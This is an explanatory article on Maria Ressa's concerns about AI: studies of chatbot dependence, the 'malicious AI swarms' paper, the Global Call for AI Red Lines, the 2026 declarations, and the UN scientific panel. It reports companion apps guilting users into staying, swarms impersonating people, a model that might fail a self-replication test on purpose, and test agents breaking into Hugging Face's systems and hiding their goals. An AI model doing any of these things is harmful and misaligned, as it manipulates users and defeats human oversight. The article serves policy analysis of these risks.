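The largest early trial on dependence came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, depended on it more and socialised less.

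However, participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use, and the study had no group that went without a chatbot. The randomised comparisons gave mixed results. Participants assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent than those assigned open-ended ones, which is not what the phrase "weaponising intimacy" suggests. In a companion study, researchers from OpenAI and MIT looked for emotional language in about 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found it concentrated among a small number of users.

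The evidence on companion apps supports Ressa better. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 user farewells across six popular apps. In roughly four out of ten, the app replied with something that would make it harder to leave, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, and did not enjoy the conversation more.

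That comes close to the mechanism Ressa describes, in which a product uses a social instinct to keep customers, but the measured effect is extra minutes of conversation. Other experiments by De Freitas found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person, at least briefly. A lonely user might reasonably accept longer conversations in exchange for that relief, though the effects of several years of use are still hard to predict. Ressa argues that companies should remove addictive features for everyone. She told Reuters that protecting only teenagers leaves adults open to the same manipulation.

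### AI swarms

Ressa co-wrote *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, a 2026 *Science* paper with more than 20 authors, led by Daniel Thilo Schroeder. The paper defines a swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal, and adjust to how people respond, with little human supervision. The agents could join an online community, learn how its members talk, and repeat an opinion in many different voices until it looked like the general view. They could also harass a journalist around the clock, or fill the web with text that later AI models would learn from.

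This would be hard to detect. Rappler's reporters spotted the fake accounts of 2016 partly by their identical captions and short friend lists, but a language model can write a different caption for each account, and an AI agent can build up a friend list over months.

The paper is a forecast and contains no experiment. Schroeder and his co-authors draw on research about persuasion, social influence and older bot networks to argue that swarms are feasible and dangerous. Some real cases are consistent with this argument. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, who is also an author of the swarms paper, found 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts. They identified the accounts because some had carelessly posted the chatbot's refusals. In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts in a Reddit debating forum for months,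 posting more than 1,700 comments before they told the moderators.

AI accounts can pass as people, but given the record of past operations, it is less clear that thousands of them could shift an election. The swarms paper notes that Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter reached few people, with 1 percent of users accounting for 70 percent of the exposure, and had no measurable effect on opinions. It argues that reliance on human labour limited that campaign and that AI removes the limit. This is plausible, but producing posts with less labour doesn't ensure that more people will read them.

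Swarms, which are agents that someone else sends to influence people, are only half of the third wave. Ressa's remark to Reuters was about the other half, agents that act for their own users. The risk from those agents depends on whether users can see what an agent chose for them and undo it. Neither the swarms paper nor the persuasion experiments test that.

### Rappler's own AI, and an app without a feed

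Ressa's newsroom, Rappler, uses AI. Its report on her 2023 summit speech opens with an AI-generated summary and a warning that the summary may contain errors. Rappler also offers readers a chatbot, Rai, that draws its answers from the site's own reporting. In 2023 OpenAI gave Rappler and nine other teams $100,000 each to experiment with letting the public help set rules for AI. Ressa has criticized both OpenAI and Facebook, which has also funded Rappler.

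Rappler also has a data forensics company, the Nerve, which investigates online manipulation (it is unrelated to the British newsletter that published the Harari conversation). Yet Ressa objects to relying on AI to detect manipulation, because it always reacts too late. By the time a campaign has left enough traces to be detected, people have read the posts. She is right about the order of events, but late detection can still help. Removing a network a month before a vote at least stops it from posting for that month.

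Her alternative is to move people to different platforms. "We drank the Kool Aid," she said of Rappler's early faith in social media, in a conversation that Poynter (2024) published. In December 2023 Rappler launched Communities, a mobile app connected to its news feed, where readers can talk to journalists and each other. It runs on Matrix, an open-source protocol. As with email, any organisation can run its own server, the servers can exchange messages, and no single company owns the network. GIJN's *How Rappler Is Building Its Own Communities to Counter AI* describes it as a possible global channel for distributing independent news. Rappler has invited other Philippine outlets to join and is now extending the model in Southeast Asia. Ressa compares such platforms to public parks.

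The design deals with her main complaint, because Rappler does not need to hold people's attention for Facebook's advertisers. It would still need moderators to keep out liars and fake accounts. The harder problem is getting people to leave Facebook, where their friends and relatives are. Reuters gave no figure for how many people use Communities.

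## What limits on AI does Ressa want, and what has come of the call for red lines?

Ressa wants governments to set binding limits on technology companies before people get hurt. Her early proposals dealt with social media platforms. Since September 2025 she has also backed an agreement on AI red lines, which are uses and behaviours of AI that every country would forbid whatever their benefits. Governments moved towards that idea in the autumn of 2026, but by early December they had not agreed on a list of red lines, and the declarations they had signed were not binding.

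### Two early plans

In 2018 Reporters Without Borders, a Paris-based press freedom organisation, set up a Commission on Information and Democracy with Ressa among its 25 members. In its declaration, the commission treated the world's information space as a common good and argued that the companies that organise it should be politically neutral, open to inspection and answerable for what they promote. Thirty governments endorsed principles based on the declaration in 2019. The next year Ressa and the Dutch politician Marietje Schaake led a follow-up group that produced 250 recommendations.

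Ressa and her fellow laureate Dmitry Muratov presented a ten-point plan in Oslo in September 2022. Three of the points are aimed at the business model. Ressa and Muratov called on governments to pass strong privacy laws, and on the European Union to enforce the one it has and ban "surveillance advertising", which targets people using records of their behaviour.

Three more would open the companies to scrutiny. Companies would have to publish independent assessments of their effect on human rights and explain how their algorithms work. The EU would use its new platform laws to make companies change how they rank content, and resist their lobbyists.

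The other four concern journalism. Ressa and Muratov wanted democracies to fund and defend reporters under attack, a planned EU media law to protect them, and the UN to appoint a special envoy for their safety. They also opposed special exemptions for media in technology laws. Some publishers wanted to stop platforms from removing their posts, but Ressa and Muratov feared that state propaganda outlets would claim the same protection.

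The EU followed the plan only in part. It banned advertising that profiles children or uses sensitive data such as religion or health, but did not ban other targeted advertising. It also went against the plan on exemptions, as its media law now generally gives recognised outlets 24 hours to respond before a large platform takes down their content.

### Safety or free speech?

Ressa argues that such rules concern public safety, not free speech, because they govern how companies collect data and rank posts rather than what people may say. But in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court reasoned that a platform that selects posts by its own standards is making editorial choices, which the constitution protects. The court did not decide whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour, which is close to the kind of ranking Ressa complains about.

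The practical objection, which is harder to answer, is that a government with power over "disinformation" can use it against its critics. Ressa knows this danger firsthand, having been convicted under a cybercrime law. Her preference for rules about design reduces it, because a ban on targeted advertising, for example, would be hard to use against a reporter. Her call in her Nobel lecture for the United States to reform or revoke Section 230 fits this argument badly. That law protects internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post, and without it a cautious company might delete a lot of lawful speech to avoid being sued.

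Companies and politicians also object that rules would slow down American AI and hand the lead to China. Ressa's answer, in her statement supporting the red lines letter, is that cooperation is "the only rational way to pursue national interests" when threats are irreversible and cross borders. A country that wins the AI race can still suffer from an engineered pandemic. This argument works well for catastrophes but less well for ordinary rules, which may put whoever adopts them first at a disadvantage. However, China already regulates its own chatbots, so American companies would not be alone in facing rules.

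### The Global Call

On 22 September 2025 Ressa spoke at a UN 80th anniversary meeting in New York. She asked governments to define, at the very least, what AI must never be allowed to do, and announced an open letter, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The campaign's launch statement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), names three organisations, rather than Ressa, as the organisers: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

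More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed the call by its launch. The signatories included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers, among them Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. The campaign's website, Global Call for AI Red Lines, now lists more than 300 people and 90 organisations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, are on the list, but their companies' chief executives are not. Several prominent Chinese scientists signed, as did the Chinese AI developer Z.ai.

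The signatories urge governments to agree internationally, by the end of 2026, on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They list disinformation and the manipulation of children alongside engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the loss of human control. Ressa's own statement likewise names both pandemics and "epistemic chaos", in which people can no longer tell what is true.

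The organisers deliberately kept the letter broad. They wrote about losing "meaningful human control" rather than human extinction, because most of the former heads of state would have refused to sign a letter built around extinction. The letter brought together people who worry about elections and people who worry about superintelligence. Ressa gave something up, because the campaign's examples of red lines include neither engagement-based ranking nor surveillance advertising, the main targets of her 2022 plan.

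### A forbidden use and a forbidden behaviour

The organisers divide possible red lines into bans on uses, which restrict people and organisations, and bans on behaviours, which restrict what the AI system itself can do. A ban on a use might forbid letting AI launch nuclear weapons. A company could break a ban on a behaviour before anyone had misused its product.

One suggested limit on how AI is used is a ban on human impersonation, meaning AI that leads people to believe they are dealing with a person. For inspectors to check compliance, a law would have to say who is responsible, when the system must disclose that it is AI, and whether one notice at the start of a long conversation is enough. Inspectors could then pose as customers. That should work for a company's chatbot, but it would not catch someone running thousands of fake accounts, who has no reason to register with a regulator.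 To catch that person, platforms would have to check that accounts belong to real people, which could expose anonymous critics of a government like Duterte's.

One of the organisers' proposed red lines would forbid AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation. To test for copying, an evaluator could put a model in a simulated network with some money and ordinary software, tell it to rent a server and start a working copy of itself there, and count how often it succeeds. The rule would need to set the success rate that counts as a violation. Evaluators would need access to a version without safeguards, and because the ban covers development, they would have to test during training as well as before release. Even then, a model that recognised the test might fail on purpose.

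"Significantly improve" is vaguer. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for their next models. If a manager's approval counts as authorisation, the rule forbids very little.

### The objections

The letter does not define any red lines, which is a fair criticism. The organisers reply that scientists and diplomats should define them, and that work has begun elsewhere. In March 2026, for example, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons reported on how people might misuse AI in its field. Leaving the definitions until later is a reasonable way to start a negotiation, but it means that the 300 signatures do not show agreement on any particular ban. The organisers also report that the same six risks "surfaced independently" at each of their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation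 and children's safety. "Independently" seems to be an overstatement, because the campaign convened the workshops and had already published similar examples.

For enforcement, they propose a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A finished AI model is harder to track than the uranium that nuclear inspectors measure, because it can be copied like any other file. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can still verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy advanced AI. Inspection is probably most practical at the large data centres where companies train their models, before copies have spread.

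The US government is the largest obstacle. Two days after Ressa's speech, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. The organisers point out that smaller powers have made treaties without the largest ones, such as the 1997 ban on landmines. But countries that joined that ban could at least destroy their own mines, whereas an AI treaty without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers.

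The organisers can be too optimistic about how much support they have. They name US Vice President JD Vance and Pope Francis among leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, and they present this as progress since the launch. But Francis had died five months before the launch, and support from Vance would be hard to reconcile with his government's position.

The signatories also disagree with one another. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed, has long doubted that language models will lead to AI with general human abilities, while the letter warns that AI could "soon far surpass human capabilities". The organisers acknowledge that their explanations may not reflect every signatory's views. Marcus's doubt is harder to hold now than it was in 2025, but several of the proposed bans are relevant even if he is right, because a chatbot can, for example, impersonate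 a person without being more intelligent than one.

### What had governments agreed by December 2026?

The organisers had proposed a more modest route to a treaty, in which, by the end of 2026, either the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations on red lines or a group of willing countries would start them.

The nearest thing to the second option came on 21 September 2026, when leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore were among the signatories. They called for mandatory testing of advanced models before companies release them, and asked UN members to "explore" an international institution that could verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.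 Exploring an institution falls short of negotiating a treaty, and the leaders did not say what the thresholds should be.

A declaration followed in Paris on 9 November. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine countries and nine companies signed it, the companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. The companies promised to disclose known risks and to keep the ability to shut down models under their control, even during training. Governments and companies also agreed to work on common tests and share information about serious incidents, but they set no shared limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the talks. CeSIA, one of the Global Call's organisers, complained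 that the text was too weak.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, by late 2027 (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The summit's final statement mainly urged investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for the most advanced systems and again called for talks on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 1 December, Хартия'97's *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026) relayed a Politico story that EU ministers had proposed a global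 agreement on AI safety.

The Global Call will almost certainly miss its deadline, but the EU's AI Act already imposes binding regional bans on some uses, such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour). In 2024, the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, but that is a political understanding with no inspectors. The Rome Declaration of July 2026 took up the same subject.

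It is also hard to say how much the campaign contributed to the autumn's diplomacy. In September the leaders cited recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards and breaking into real computers. The Paris signatories listed several earlier initiatives they were building on, but not the Global Call.

### The UN AI Panel

Ressa also has influence through the panel she chairs with Bengio, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel assesses research for governments but does not make rules. The United Nations says the panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to Euronews (2026), Guterres said the panel would let every country take part "on an equal footing", whatever its technical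 capacity.

In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, with a chapter on human rights, information and democracy. The panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with what AI can do. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may get it too late. On influence over people, the panel concluded that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions", such as targeting and amplification, rather than individual outputs. Ressa has been saying something very similar about platforms since 2022, though the panel's conclusion does not settle how large the harm is.

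Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, praises that sentence but argues that the rest of the report undermines it. He traces official definitions of AI to 2019, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wrote of systems with "human-defined objectives". The panel instead describes machines that "perceive, learn and act", and leaves out the people who build them. Salvaggio blames this on Bengio's concern with AI escaping human control, and thinks such warnings help advertise AI companies' products.

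He is right that the wording changed, and the definition is odd for a panel led by Ressa, who insists on naming the companies responsible. But a definition doesn't decide who is liable, and a warning that makes good publicity can still be true. In September the panel examined a real case in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) attributes the breach partly to neglect of basic cybersecurity. The panel worried more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. Both explanations involve choices that people at a company made.

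The panel's independence is a separate problem. Three wealthy governments and a private fund built on technology money pay for its work, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in Byline Times' *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". The charge in the headline and summary is against the panel as a whole, and neither names Ressa. Such conflicts don't prove that anyone changed a finding, but readers need to know about them. Ressa also has a connection to declare, because Rappler has taken money from OpenAI.

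Other scientific bodies have clearer procedures. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while a committee of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, reviews its experts' declarations in confidence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so they passed a vague resolution that did not specify who would write the panel's rules.

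### Can a campaigner chair the panel?

Both of the panel's co-chairs signed the Global Call before their appointment, and the Assembly still chose them. Experts can have opinions, and the panel's 38 other members can disagree with the co-chairs. But the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and the Global Call prescribes a treaty with a deadline. In 2010, a review of the IPCC warned its leaders that straying into advocacy could only damage the IPCC's credibility.

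The difficulty is more specific in Ressa's case because the Global Call's organisers want the panel to publish a brief setting out a scientific consensus on red lines. If it does, a campaign Ressa announced will be citing a panel she chairs. She also still takes part in public debate. At the 2026 Social Good Summit in Manila, she and Yuval Noah Harari discussed why companies should not race to build superintelligence, according to Kiripost's *Manila Summit Warns Against Race to Superintelligence*.

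She could keep both roles and leave any work on red lines to members who have not signed the letter. Bengio would have to do the same, so neither of the panel's chairs would work on the question governments most want answered.
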